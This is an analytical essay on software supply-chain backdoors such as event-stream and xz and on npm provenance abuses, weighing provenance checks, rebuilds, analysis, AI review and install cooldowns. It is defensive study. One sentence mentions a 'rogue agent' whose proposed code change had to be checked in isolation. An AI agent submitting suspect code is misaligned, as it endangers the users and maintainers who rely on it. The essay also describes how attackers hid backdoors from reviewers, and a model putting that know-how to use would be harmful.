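Rebuilding the machines made future packages safer but could not show whether the packages they had already produced were clean. In *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates*, Cascadian (2024) recompiled some of those packages from source and compared the results with Debian's files. Eleven security updates and the repaired xz package matched bit for bit. If someone had tampered with the originals during the build, a clean rebuild should have differed.

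Reproducible Builds (2024), the project that promotes this method, concluded that Debian could claim "with some confidence" that nobody had interfered with the builds. That is a little generous, because Cascadian had not yet tried the largest packages, including Firefox and Chromium, and warned that the test machine might itself have run the vulnerable xz at some point. But the check showed whether the infected machines had produced altered software, which no arrival record could have done.

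### The copies that nobody recalled

None of this caught the backdoored container images that Binarly found on Docker Hub in August 2025. The affected Debian images with date labels were from 11 March 2024, in the middle of the month when the backdoor was circulating. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Debian's maintainers told Binarly they had made "an intentional choice to leave these artifacts available as a historical curiosity". They considered it extremely unlikely that the conditions for using the backdoor would be met in a container.

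The images that other people had built on Debian's were hard to find because Docker's API has no way to look up which images use a given base. Binarly had to fetch the images in its hand-picked repositories and check each one for layers from the 12 backdoored Debian images. It did not look for further images built on the ones it found.

An organisation that kept its own first-seen record could have searched it in seconds, but would have found the backdoor only if the record included the layers or packages inside each image. Someone who downloaded the affected Jenkins image for the first time in 2025 would have logged a new image with its own name, digest and publisher. None of these would have matched a list of bad xz versions, even though the backdoor had been public for more than a year. Binarly found the first 12 affected images by scanning the programs inside images for the technique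 the backdoor used to take control.

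## Which checks could have justified a refusal

A gate can hold flatmap-stream 0.1.1 or xz 5.6.0 because the file is new, but refusing it requires another reason. Most standard checks would have found nothing wrong with either release. Some would have found a real discrepancy, but for xz it would have been hard to spot among dozens of harmless ones.

The table shows what each check would probably have returned before anyone discovered the attacks. The results are reconstructions from later analyses, because no published account describes anyone running all these checks at the time.

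| Check | flatmap-stream 0.1.1 | xz 5.6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's account or signature | Valid | Valid |
| Lists of known malware and vulnerabilities | No match | No match |
| Comparing the archive with the repository | Malicious code only in the archive | Malicious build script only in the archive, among dozens of harmless extra files |
| Rebuilding from the published files | Copay's app comes out the same, malicious code included | The library comes out the same, backdoor included |
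| Rebuilding from the repository | The minified file comes out different | The library comes out different |
| Static analysis, which inspects code without running it | A loader and encrypted text with no obvious purpose | A dense build script of a familiar kind, and unreadable test files |
| Test run | Normal results, with a warning about outdated encryption | Normal results in most settings, memory errors in some |

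### Valid signatures and valid provenance

The xz tarballs had valid signatures because Jia Tan was entitled to sign them. Otto Kekäläinen, a Debian developer, told the podcast Open Source Security that all the keys and version tags matched. A signature check catches someone who swaps a file on its way to Debian, and nobody had done that. He adds in his audit that a valid signature proves only that some key signed the file, so a packager must separately establish whose key it is. For xz, that would have identified Jia Tan, the project's co-maintainer.

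Provenance gives the recipient more information because it records how a release was built. On npm it often comes with Trusted Publishing, which became generally available in July 2025. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains how Trusted Publishing works. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file (a list of steps for GitHub's CI machines) may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. Maintainers therefore no longer need a long-lived token that someone could steal.

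In 2026, attackers repeatedly used this process to publish malware with genuine provenance. In May, a worm released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development tools. Security Boulevard (2026) calls it the first documented worm to ship packages with valid signed provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another such package in September.

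On 28 August, someone from outside the project exploited the release workflow of openapi-react-query-codegen, a tool that generates code for web apps. Sharma (2026) reports in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* that the malicious releases ran the attacker's code during installation. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) counts ten malicious versions, all with valid provenance. Wiz (2026) counts eight, available for about three hours. Wiz probably left out two development builds, since Sharma describes eight of the ten as stable releases.

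A gate that required valid provenance would have admitted all ten. The version numbers were a better clue. The public malware record at OSV (2026) shows that the eight stable releases came in pairs on four release lines, from 0.5 to 3.0. Few projects have reason to update four release lines twice each in one evening. An urgent security fix could produce a similar pattern, so the pattern would have justified a hold and a question to the maintainer more than an outright refusal.

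In a June attack on Red Hat's npm packages, the provenance contained a good reason to refuse the releases. The attacker used an employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious packages. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, points out that the provenance was accurate, since Red Hat's pipeline had built the packages. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that the attacker ran a counterfeit workflow from short-lived branches, which are side copies of a repository's code. npm accepted the releases because it checked the workflow's filename and not the branch. The provenance recorded the branch, but nobody checked it. A gate that admitted only releases built from the project's protected main branch would have refused them all.

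The security company Bloom found a flaw, made public in October, in how npm identified trusted repositories. npm used their names, although GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository, someone else could sometimes claim the old name and gain the right to publish the package. Zorz reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages and demonstrated the problem on a package of its own. A release published this way would have had valid provenance listing the attacker's repository under the maintainer's old name. An admission record would have shown the change if it stored GitHub's permanent number, but not if it stored only names.

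GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. Unused trust settings now expire after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties a setting to the repository's permanent identity. In its statement to Zorz, GitHub did not say whether this also covers packages that had published before the change. Bloom's researcher said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

So provenance is most useful when the gate can compare it with a repository, branch and workflow specified in advance. That comparison would have caught the intruder at Red Hat, but right9ctrl and Tan were legitimate maintainers and could have passed it. Tan made the xz release archives by hand, as Collin had before, so neither maintainer's releases would have met a provenance requirement. If the project had made the archives on GitHub's machines, as Lins and colleagues recommend for projects in general, the instructions for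 making them would have had to be in the repository, where other people could read them.

### Comparing the archive with the repository

Both attackers kept part or all of the malicious code out of the public repository, so comparing the repository with the released archive would have exposed code that most reviewers never saw.

Arvanitis and colleagues write that the malicious code was available from npm but not from GitHub. They refer to event-stream's repository, although the harmful file belonged to flatmap-stream. A team that compared only event-stream's archive with its source would have missed that file. It would also have had to compare every transitive dependency, which for the median npm project means hundreds of packages.

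Minified files are harder to check against a repository because a program generates them just before release, so they often differ from anything in it. A checker would have had to minify flatmap-stream's source again, with the same tool and settings, and compare the result with the published file. The attacker's addition would then have stood out because flatmap-stream contained very little other code.

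A reviewer of xz had much more to look through. In 2025 Kekäläinen audited the package to see whether a careful Debian packager could have spotted the backdoor while importing version 5.6.0. He downloaded Debian's stored copies of xz, verified their signatures, compared successive versions, and compared an archive with the repository. He concluded that the backdoor was "not detectable with reasonable effort".

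The file Tan had altered was new to the archive, so a packager comparing 5.6.0 with the previous release would have seen a whole new script instead of a few suspicious changed lines. The file belonged to Autotools, an old set of programs for generating build scripts. Autotools files are full of commands that would look alarming anywhere else.

Optimized by Otto identifies only one clue, a version number in the file's header that was far too high. Other Debian packages contained ordinary copies of the same file with much lower numbers. Kekäläinen told Open Source Security that he could see Tan's changes once he compared the file with those copies, but that discovering them would have been very hard. He considered such checks far too much work to do routinely, and suggested that projects stop using Autotools.

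That is convincing for a volunteer who reads files by hand, but less so for software, which could store a digest of every published version of these shared build files and flag any copy that matches none of them. There would be false alarms, because some projects customise the files for good reasons. But a reviewer would have had one unusual file to examine instead of tens of thousands of unmatched lines, and could have refused the release until someone explained the changes.

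A simpler rule would accept only archives that GitHub or a similar service generates automatically from the repository. This would have kept Tan's script out but also excluded most other software. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the automatic archives. For another 9, the origin of the code was unclear, and the rest relied on separately made archives or a different distribution channel. Some projects have no public repository. Lins and colleagues quote the maintainer of Postfix, a widely used mail server, who said he would never want to share code before releasing it.

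Debian would also have to fix problems of its own. Kekäläinen knew of no system at Debian that checks whether source archives come from the upstream projects. He had found packages whose Debian maintainers assembled the archive themselves because that was easier than configuring the automatic download. None that he knew of were malicious, but a gate that refused every archive that didn't match upstream's would have stopped them too.

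### Would the attacker have used the repository instead?

After the attack, Debian developers discussed validating tarballs against repositories. One objection was that Tan could have defeated this check by putting the build script in the repository as well, so that the two matched. The reply was that the code would have been more exposed there.

The events support both sides to some extent. Most of the backdoor was in the repository for almost five weeks without anyone recognising it, but that part was in binary test files, which people cannot read. The build script was text, and Tan took care to keep it out of the repository. Lins and colleagues note that Tan added its name to the list of files that Git ignores. Tan evidently thought the script was less likely to be noticed in the tarball, and knew the project's habits well enough to judge.

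In the July 2026 attack on AsyncAPI, the code did go into the repositories. Microsoft found that the attacker had stolen the credentials of an automated account, added a heavily disguised loader to one source file in each package, and let the project's own workflows publish the result. An archive built from those files would have matched the repository, so comparing the two would have given no reason to refuse. The reviewer would have had to ask who approved the change.

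The comparison is therefore worth making, but it mainly forces an attacker to work where other people might look, and how much that helps depends on whether anyone does. Lins and colleagues recommend that projects require a second person to approve each change. According to Kekäläinen, the change that added the malicious test files went straight into xz's main code without a formal proposal. A second reviewer could have asked why the change added test files but no tests. That reviewer would probably have been Collin, who was overworked and trusted Tan. He still would not have seen the script in the tarball.

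Lins and colleagues also suggest that projects verify a contributor's real identity before making them a maintainer. Debian maintainers already meet in person and check identity documents before they vouch for each other's keys. This might have been the hardest check for Tan to pass, if Tan was an invented person. The paper acknowledges that the proposal has serious drawbacks. Attackers can steal identities or bribe the people who hold them, and developers of privacy tools may face reprisals if governments learn who they are. A company's gate also could not make the developers of several hundred npm packages verify their identities. It could only refuse packages from people whose identity it cannot confirm, which would exclude much of npm.

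### Rebuilding the software from source

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets an identical file. Debian used reproducible builds after the xz disclosure to check whether its infected build machines had altered other packages.

Rebuilding would not have exposed the backdoor in xz itself. Lins and colleagues point out that a reproducible build is no help if it starts from a compromised tarball. Debian's packagers would have rebuilt 5.6.0 from Tan's archive and got the same backdoored library. Likewise, someone who rebuilt the affected Copay wallet with the same dependencies would have produced the same key-stealing app, because flatmap-stream altered the app during every release build.

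Building xz once from the tarball and once from the repository, then comparing the compiled libraries, would have been more revealing than comparing the source files. Freund reported that the repository alone did not produce the backdoor, so the two libraries should have differed. Translations, manuals and change logs do not end up in the compiled library, so this comparison would have removed many harmless differences, though probably not all of them.

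The rebuild would have had to follow the distribution's normal packaging process, because the script did nothing in any other build, so neither library would have contained the backdoor.

Lins and colleagues propose a public log that links the digest of each release to an exact version of its source. Anyone could then rebuild the release from that source and compare the results. For xz, this comparison would have shown a mismatch only if the log counted the repository, rather than the tarball, as the source. The researchers therefore also want projects to generate their tarballs reproducibly, so that outsiders can check where every extra file came from.

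The Debian objection applies here too. If the script had been in the repository, both builds would have contained the backdoor and matched. Reproducible builds can show that a program was built from its published source, but someone still has to decide whether that source is safe.

### What static analysis could have found

Arvanitis and colleagues assessed how common defences would have handled the event-stream attack. They reasoned from the code and did not run the tools, so their conclusions are informed estimates. A check for known vulnerabilities would have missed the attack because nobody had reported it yet. Pinning versions might have delayed it, but Copay's developers could still have updated by hand.

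They thought static analysis alone probably would not have detected the attack. A tool could easily have read the minified loader, but the later stages were encrypted. They added that developers usually run these tools on a project's development code, which did not contain the attack.

However, a gate can hold the release without working out that the code steals bitcoin. Version 0.1.0 of flatmap-stream was a small function for processing streams of data. Version 0.1.1 also decrypted text from a test file and tried to run the result as code. Arvanitis and colleagues say that the cryptography terms in the data file would look suspicious in a package like this, although the attacker had encoded them so that a casual reader would not see them.

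A rule requiring an explanation whenever a small package gained the ability to decrypt and run hidden code would have justified refusing flatmap-stream 0.1.1. The rule would have worked best for a team that already had 0.1.0 for comparison. Arvanitis and colleagues do not estimate how often honest updates would trigger it. It would have been much less useful for xz, because build scripts normally run commands and transform files.

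They were more optimistic about active learning and regeneration, in which a program feeds many inputs to a library, observes the outputs, and writes a replacement that behaves the same way. The replacement leaves out anything the library does secretly. They think this would probably have worked on event-stream, though one of them, Nikos Vasilakis, had helped to develop the technique. The technique suits a short function like flatmap. Replacing xz would be far harder, because the replacement would have to reproduce a complicated file format exactly and run nearly as fast.

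Code debloating, which removes parts of a program that never seem to run, might also have helped. The malicious stages ran so rarely that a debloating tool could have deleted them as dead code. Either technique could have made the package safer to accept, though it would not have given a reviewer a reason to refuse it.

### Why a test run can miss waiting code

Running a program shows only what it does under the conditions of that run. If malicious code first checks for a particular app, operating system or user, and the test does not provide it, the program behaves normally. Repeating the test does not help if every run fails the same condition. The attacker chooses the condition, and the tester usually does not know it. No ordinary test would have included a well-funded wallet in a release build of Copay, or the secret key needed to trigger the xz backdoor.

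Arvanitis and colleagues conclude that dynamic analysis, which monitors a program while it runs, was highly unlikely to have detected the event-stream attack on its own. That is right about the later stages but too pessimistic about the loader, which ran in every project that loaded flatmap-stream. Outside Copay, the loader's attempt at decryption failed, but it still caused the warning that Jayden Seric reported in October 2018, in a project that had nothing to do with bitcoin. A gate that recorded which system functions a package used could have detected the same attempt in an ordinary test.

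Arvanitis and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which a team would record a package's normal behavior and compare later releases with that baseline. They question how useful it would be in practice, since monitoring slows programs down and few companies do it on live systems. Speed matters less at an admission gate, where a test can take a few extra minutes.

The xz backdoor also left traces that dynamic testing detected. Red Hat's testers saw memory errors almost four weeks before Freund's disclosure, and Freund began investigating because of unusual processor use. But a memory error is a weak reason to suspect sabotage, because software without backdoors produces them all the time. Tan also had an explanation and a new release, 5.6.1, ready. A stricter gate could have refused 5.6.1 until someone other than its publisher had explained the errors. That rule would have delayed many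 legitimate fixes, because most of them also come from the person who made the mistake.

Automated testing could also have been misleading. Google's OSS-Fuzz tested xz continuously, but Tan had arranged for it to leave out the feature that the backdoor later used. Lins and colleagues note that Google let each project decide which parts of its code to test. A clean result should therefore count for less when the publisher controls the tests than when the recipient has chosen them.

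### Limiting what a package can do

A gate can still restrict a package when its checks give no reason to refuse it. Arvanitis and colleagues were unsure whether running Copay's whole build in a sandbox, an environment with limited permissions, would have helped, because the build legitimately needed to change files and the operating system could not attribute a change to a particular package. But a sandbox around flatmap-stream alone would probably have worked, because a stream-processing function has no reason to touch the disk. The attempt to alter the barcode library would have failed, and a report of that attempt would have been an excellent reason to reject the package.

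Android's developers moved the code that decodes audio and video into restricted processes after a serious vulnerability called Stagefright, and web browsers separate their components in much the same way. Lins and colleagues propose isolating compression libraries similarly. The xz backdoor could interfere with logins because the compression library ran inside sshd. If the library had run in a separate process with few permissions, the backdoor would not have had access to them.

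The main burden of sandboxing is the programming work. Lins and colleagues consider the loss of speed manageable, but each existing sandbox needed a custom design, and they knew of no general tool to automate the work. A company installing xz could not have added this protection at its gate, because the developers of sshd, systemd or the distribution would have had to make the change.

### Asking an AI model to review the update

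Much of Kekäläinen's argument rests on how little time people have. He told Open Source Security that a new release can change tens of thousands of lines, and that no packager will read them all every two months just in case some are malicious. A reviewer who did would also have to tell sabotage from ordinary bad code. A language model can read that much in minutes, so the amount of text is no longer a good reason to skip the review.

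Optimized by Otto suggests comparing two archives with Diffoscope, a tool from Debian's developers that reports the differences. The user then gives the report to a model and asks for any changes that might have introduced a backdoor. Kekäläinen said in the interview that he had tried this and the model "didn't spot anything".

This is weak evidence about whether AI would have stopped the xz attack. He did not name the model or say which versions he compared. The examples in his written audit use versions 5.6.4, 5.8.0 and 5.8.1, all released after Collin removed the backdoor. If he gave the model one of those reports, it was correct to find nothing malicious. We also can't estimate how often a model raises false alarms from one informal trial, and models have improved greatly since 2025.

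A success would have been hard to interpret too. By 2025 the xz attack had been famous for more than a year, and many public analyses named the altered files. A model trained on them could have recognised the backdoor from a filename without analysing the code. The same is true of the event-stream attack, which has been public since 2018. Hiding the names would help only a little, because published analyses also reproduce much of the code. A fair test would use malicious releases that appeared after the model's training ended, mixed with many ordinary updates.

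The ordinary updates matter because malicious releases are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one release in 10,000 is malicious, and that a model catches 90% of malicious releases but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In 10,000 releases, it would raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones. A reviewer who had dismissed dozens of false alarms might well dismiss a real one too.

Even so, a team could tolerate that error rate. The median npm project, with an estimated 870 to 1,740 new versions a year, would get 9 to 17 false alarms a year. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of clean releases, the project would get 87 to 174. At that higher rate, a Linux distribution that takes in 200 packages a day would get about 20 false alarms a day.

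AI review has worked better as a second opinion on code that someone already suspects, as when Sinan Can Demir checked the rogue agent's proposed change both with Claude and by running it in isolation. A gate could similarly combine methods: compare the archive with the repository, rebuild what it can, and ask a model to explain the remaining differences. For xz 5.6.0, those differences would have included an altered copy of a widely shared build file. The model could have compared that file with the ordinary copies in other Debian packages, a check Kekäläinen thought was too much to ask of a volunteer.

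## How long discovery took, and whether waiting would have helped

Even when its checks find nothing wrong, a gate can refuse any release younger than a set age, which gives other people time to find problems first. This waiting period, often called a cooldown, would have stopped the event-stream and xz attacks only if it had lasted longer than people took to discover them. Both discoveries were slow and partly accidental.

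### A warning from nodemon

On 29 October 2018, Jayden Seric asked why the development tool nodemon was printing a warning about outdated encryption. He was using version 11 of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser and had come out less than a week earlier. He could not work out the cause.

Three weeks later, on 20 November, a developer named Ayrton Sparling realised that the warning came from an attack. Seric posted an urgent message on Twitter, but few people noticed it. By his account, he filled in npm's form for reporting malicious packages the next day, but it sent him to an error page and he received no confirmation, so he tweeted at the company too. npm did not answer him. It removed the package on 26 November, after the story had spread widely.

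npm then announced that it had learned of the attack the previous morning. Seric replied that he had reported it a week earlier. Within an hour an npm executive contacted him and explained that nobody had been watching the company's Twitter mentions over the Thanksgiving weekend. npm posted a new statement without the claim. Nodemon's maintainer had been quicker, responding 22 hours after Sparling's discovery and releasing a clean version soon afterwards.

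Flatmap-stream 0.1.1 was on npm for 52 days. Twenty-four days passed before Seric reported the warning, 22 more before Sparling explained it, and another six before npm acted. The attacker's concealment of the code did not cause the final six-day delay, and a working report form might have prevented most of it.

### Half a second at login

Over several weeks, Andres Freund noticed that SSH logins on Debian's unstable release were using a lot of processor time. He also saw errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He found the half-second delay when he timed a login attempt with a nonexistent username.

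Freund then recorded which instructions the processor carried out with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the recordings diverged. The delay occurred because the backdoor had to search tables in memory for the functions it needed before it could interfere with logins. Freund stressed in his disclosure that he was not a security researcher.

Freund sent an early report to Debian's security team because he still thought the problem was specific to Debian. Later he alerted a private mailing list that Linux distributors use to coordinate their response to vulnerabilities. He did not report it to the xz project because one of its maintainers appeared to be involved. Debian went back to older code on 28 March 2024, and Freund published his findings the next day.

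By then xz 5.6.0 had been public for 34 days and 5.6.1 for 20. Red Hat's testers had seen memory errors nine days after 5.6.0 came out, but Freund didn't explain them until 24 days later. The distributors then responded in about a day, while npm had taken six days to respond to the event-stream backdoor.

In both cases, somebody found the attack by following up a small fault that most people would have ignored, not through a scanner or scheduled audit. With slightly worse luck, either attack could have lasted much longer, so 46 and 34 days are poor guides to how long another patient attacker might go unnoticed.

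### Would 7, 14, 30 or 60 days have been enough?

The table applies four waiting periods to the three malicious releases, counting from the day the attacker published each one. A date in the last four columns is the first day that waiting period would have allowed the release. "Blocked" means people discovered the attack, and the registry or distributors withdrew the release, before the waiting period ended.

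| Release | Published | Days until discovery | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flatmap-stream 0.1.1 | 5 October 2018 | 46 (52 until removal) | 12 October | 19 October | 4 November | Blocked |
| xz 5.6.0 | 24 February 2024 | 34 | 2 March | 9 March | 25 March | Blocked |
| xz 5.6.1 | 9 March 2024 | 20 | 16 March | 23 March | Blocked | Blocked |

A two-week wait would have let in all three releases, and a 60-day wait would have let in none. A 30-day wait would have kept out xz 5.6.1, but four days before the disclosure it would have let in 5.6.0, which also contained a backdoor.

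A waiting period shortens exposure even if it ends before the backdoor is discovered. With a 30-day rule, xz 5.6.0 would have been available to the organisation for four days before disclosure instead of 34, and flatmap-stream 0.1.1 for 22 days before removal instead of 52. A team that updates once a month might well not have updated during those shorter periods, but a CI host that does a fresh install several times a day would still have received the malicious code, a month later.

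npm's slow response also matters here. A team with a 50-day rule would have received flatmap-stream 0.1.1 on 24 November, four days after Sparling had publicly identified it. Waiting helps only if news of the discovery reaches the gate, usually because the registry removes the release or someone adds it to a list of known malware.

The rule must also cover transitive dependencies. Event-stream 3.3.6 was already 26 days old when the malicious version of flatmap-stream appeared. A 14-day rule that applied only to packages a team chose directly would have allowed event-stream, and with it the malicious flatmap-stream on the day it was released.

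Debian already had its own waiting period. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *package managers need to cool down* that new packages move from unstable to testing after 2 to 10 days, depending on their urgency and whether they have automated tests. Debian's revised package of xz 5.6.0 entered unstable on 28 February and reached testing six days later, with the backdoor still in it. The backdoor stayed out of Debian's stable release only because the wait for a stable release is much longer.

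Nesbitt argues that Linux distributions have less need for an added delay, because their maintainers review each change and tend to notice suspicious install scripts. Xz is a clear exception, since packagers handled the backdoored release and it still got into Debian, Fedora and openSUSE.

Packagers were also under pressure to hurry. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Jia Tan began emailing a Fedora packager about updating to the new version three days after releasing 5.6.0. On 25 March Hans Jansen asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and other accounts with no history elsewhere on the internet supported him. Debian updated two days later. On 28 March Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same. A fixed waiting period would have given them an impersonal reason to say no.

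### Attacks that lasted only hours

A much shorter wait would have protected users from many recent attacks. In November 2025 the developer William Woodruff argued for dependency cooldowns, examining ten supply chain attacks. Nesbitt reports that eight of them were dangerous for less than a week, and concludes that a seven-day wait would have kept most of the attacks from reaching users.

Some malicious releases were available for less than a day. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that one malicious release of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, was available for about 12 hours in December 2024, and its successor for one hour. In March 2026 an attacker hijacked the account of a maintainer of Axios, a very popular JavaScript package for making web requests, and released malicious versions on both of its release lines within 39 minutes.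 Schneider writes in *Dependency cooldowns* that these versions were available on npm for only a few hours and that a waiting period would probably have made the attack "a non-event". That same month, malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for using language models, were also available for only hours.

The Axios attacker, like right9ctrl, hid the harmful code in a new dependency. A rule that checked only direct dependencies would again have missed that package, though here it would have held back the new version of Axios itself.

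For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, offered a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's *Security notice* says that the malicious code tried to give an attacker lasting remote access to the user's machine. Errors in the code and a lack of administrator rights would have prevented this on most machines, but the code still sent the attacker information about those machines. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users were affected. The Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, lists two malicious versions instead of one but gives the same hours.

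Cursor removed the extension, shut down the whole marketplace, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service. It had no evidence that Anthropic's official distribution was affected. A one-day wait would have protected users who already had an earlier version, but the two-hour default delay in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code would not have been long enough. That delay applies only to automatic updates, and Nesbitt notes that extensions from a few trusted publishers skip it.

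Two differences may explain why these attacks ended sooner than the ones on event-stream and xz. The real owner of a hijacked account can raise the alarm, but in a maintainer takeover the account's owner is the attacker. Malware that steals credentials from everyone who installs it also leaves far more evidence than code that activates only for a particular wallet app or key.

Some attacks involve no new release to trigger a waiting period. Schneider explains that the attackers who compromised Trivy, a security scanner, redirected existing version labels in its GitHub repositories to malicious code. Projects that used those labels received the code under the same version number. A gate that recorded the exact commit would have detected the change, but one that checked only the version's age might not have. Nesbitt adds that code stored in Git can have more than one date, sometimes months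 apart, so a rule has to specify which one to use.

### Packages that went unnoticed for years

A sample of well-known attacks probably makes discovery look faster than it usually is, because it includes only attacks that someone has found. The long-lived ones may still be undiscovered. Woodruff partly accounted for this by claiming only that cooldowns stop most of the highly visible attacks that affect large numbers of people (quoted in Willison, 2025).

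The MALFEX campaign was much less visible. Two security companies, CloudSEK and Checkmarx, attributed it to one person who had published 12 npm packages since August 2023, eight of them malicious. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) reported on 7 October that three were still available. The malicious packages targeted Windows computers, and between them installed remote-control software and a program that stole data from browsers, messaging apps and cryptocurrency wallets.

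One package, function-flag, accounted for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. It first appeared in July 2024, and its newest version was 429 days old when the report came out. A 60-day wait, or even a one-year wait, would have let it in. Another package, function-color, contained no malware of its own but listed function-flag as a dependency.

*CHASE* (2026) gives an older example from PyPI, a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud services. It had been there since March 2021 but was not discovered until November 2024. It had 37,100 downloads, almost the same number as function-flag.

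Low use probably helps to explain these long delays. Function-flag averaged fewer than 50 downloads a day, while event-stream had more than 1.5 million a week. Fewer users meant fewer people to notice a problem and less reason for researchers to look. A gate could treat a release's age as evidence of safety only if many other people had used the release in that time. Even this rule would not have caught flatmap-stream, which was popular and 46 days old when Sparling identified it.

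npm's new rule on install scripts would have helped more against function-flag than any waiting period. The package used an install script to download its malware, and npm version 12 blocks such scripts by default.

### The settings available in late 2026

By late 2026 most of the main package managers for JavaScript and Python could refuse recent releases. So could the update bots, which watch for new versions and propose changes to a project's dependencies. The table draws on Nesbitt's survey, except that the date of pip 26.1 comes from Willison and Renovate's starting date comes from *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026).

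| Tool | What it does | Waiting period available since | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Installs JavaScript packages | February 2026 (version 11.10.0) | Version 11.17.0 added a list of exempt packages |
| pnpm | Installs JavaScript packages | September 2025 (version 10.16) | Covers transitive dependencies; allows exemptions |
| pip | Installs Python packages | January 2026 (version 26.0) | Accepted only fixed dates until version 26.1 in April |
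| uv | Installs Python packages | December 2025 (version 0.9.17) | Accepted fixed dates earlier; allows a different setting for each package |
| Dependabot | Proposes updates on GitHub | July 2025 | Waits three days by default; security updates skip the wait |
| Renovate | Proposes updates | 2019 | Its "best practices" settings wait three days for npm packages |

A fixed cutoff, such as refusing anything published after 1 March, gives a developer the same packages whenever they repeat the installation. If the rule instead refuses anything published in the last seven days, the cutoff is rolling. It keeps blocking new releases but allows each one once it is seven days old.

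Renovate's original setting was meant to protect projects from withdrawn releases, not from attacks. npm let publishers withdraw a release within 72 hours, so a project that adopted one immediately could break. Tanaka and colleagues say that the tools released in 2025 and 2026 added their settings explicitly to protect against malicious updates.

Support elsewhere is uneven. Nesbitt found open proposals for Go and for PHP's Composer, an experimental version for Rust, and no discussion for Maven or Gradle, which many Java projects use. A project that relies on an update bot to enforce the wait is still exposed when a developer runs an install command by hand. The tools also use at least 14 names for the setting, which makes it easy to get wrong. Tanaka and colleagues found a project whose four-day wait had no effect because it had written "default" where Dependabot expected "default-days".

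Researchers studied 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot, from July 2025 to April 2026, before a three-day waiting period became the default. Only 135 had adopted a waiting period. Where the researchers could establish a motive, it was nearly always security, and many of these projects were responding to a warning from an automated checker. Of the general delay settings still in use, 64.3% were seven days.

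A seven-day wait is a reasonable response to the attacks in Woodruff's sample, as is the 24 to 72 hours that Nesbitt suggests for coding agents in a separate article. But neither would have stopped the event-stream or xz attacks. The longest fixed wait in Nesbitt's survey is Snyk's 21 days for automatic upgrades. That would have held back xz 5.6.1 until one day after the disclosure, but it would have let through xz 5.6.0 and flatmap-stream 0.1.1.

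### What if everybody waited?

A waiting period depends on someone else finding the problem. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait rely on others to install new releases and suffer the consequences. He doubts that waiting could work as a rule for everyone, and considers it unfair even if it protects those who do it.

Whether he is right depends on how people find the malicious code. Suppose they can find it only by running the release, and that this takes 34 days, as it did with xz 5.6.0. If everybody waits 30 days before installing it, discovery moves to day 64, still 34 days after they install it, so the wait makes nobody safer. If a security company can instead find the code by scanning the published file on the first day, everybody can wait a week and avoid installing it.

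Both discoveries support Paterson's argument. Seric saw the warning because he was running a tool that contained the malicious code, and Freund was using a release of Debian that takes new software early. If both had waited 30 days, they would probably have found the attacks later. The argument is weaker for malware that a scanner can recognise, and Nesbitt presents cooldowns as a way to give researchers and security companies time to detect it.

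Instead of leaving a new release untouched for a week, an organisation could run it on an isolated machine with no passwords or keys and investigate any new warnings, errors or delays. This would still miss malicious code that does nothing in a test, but the results would add to the evidence that others rely on.

insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, is more dismissive. Woodruff had called cooldowns free, easy and highly effective, and insanitybit accepts only that they are easy. It is fair to doubt that they are free, because a delay also postpones useful changes. The doubt about effectiveness goes too far for attacks like the one on Axios, where even one day would have made a large difference.

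Waiting is most harmful when a new release fixes a vulnerability because, as Willison points out, every hour of delay gives attackers another hour to exploit the old version. He recommends reading release notes and watching security advisories, which are public notices about known vulnerabilities. In the event-stream attack, for example, Nodemon's maintainer soon released a version without flatmap-stream, but a team with a strict seven-day rule would have had to keep the old version for another week or make an exception.

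Most tools allow exceptions to the waiting period. Dependabot skips its own for security updates and sets pnpm to do the same. Bundler, which installs Ruby packages, lets a developer turn the wait off for one installation. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, drops it automatically when the version a project already uses has a published advisory.

An advisory from someone other than the publisher is a better basis for exempting a security fix from the wait than the publisher's own description, although it can take time to arrive. If the publisher's description were enough, xz 5.6.1, which Tan presented as a fix for the memory errors, could have skipped the wait.

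### Steering agents to the latest release

Coding agents have made outdated dependencies a more immediate concern. They may choose a version from their training data, even if its publisher has since replaced it many times. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, November 2026) proposes to prevent this by making the agent use the latest release, and calls any other choice stale.

YUL is a program that checks each dependency an agent is about to add, whether by editing a file such as package.json or by running an install command. It looks up the latest version in the package registry and blocks the change if the agent has named an older version, a range that excludes the latest one, or a package that does not exist. The agent then receives an explanation of the problem and tries again.

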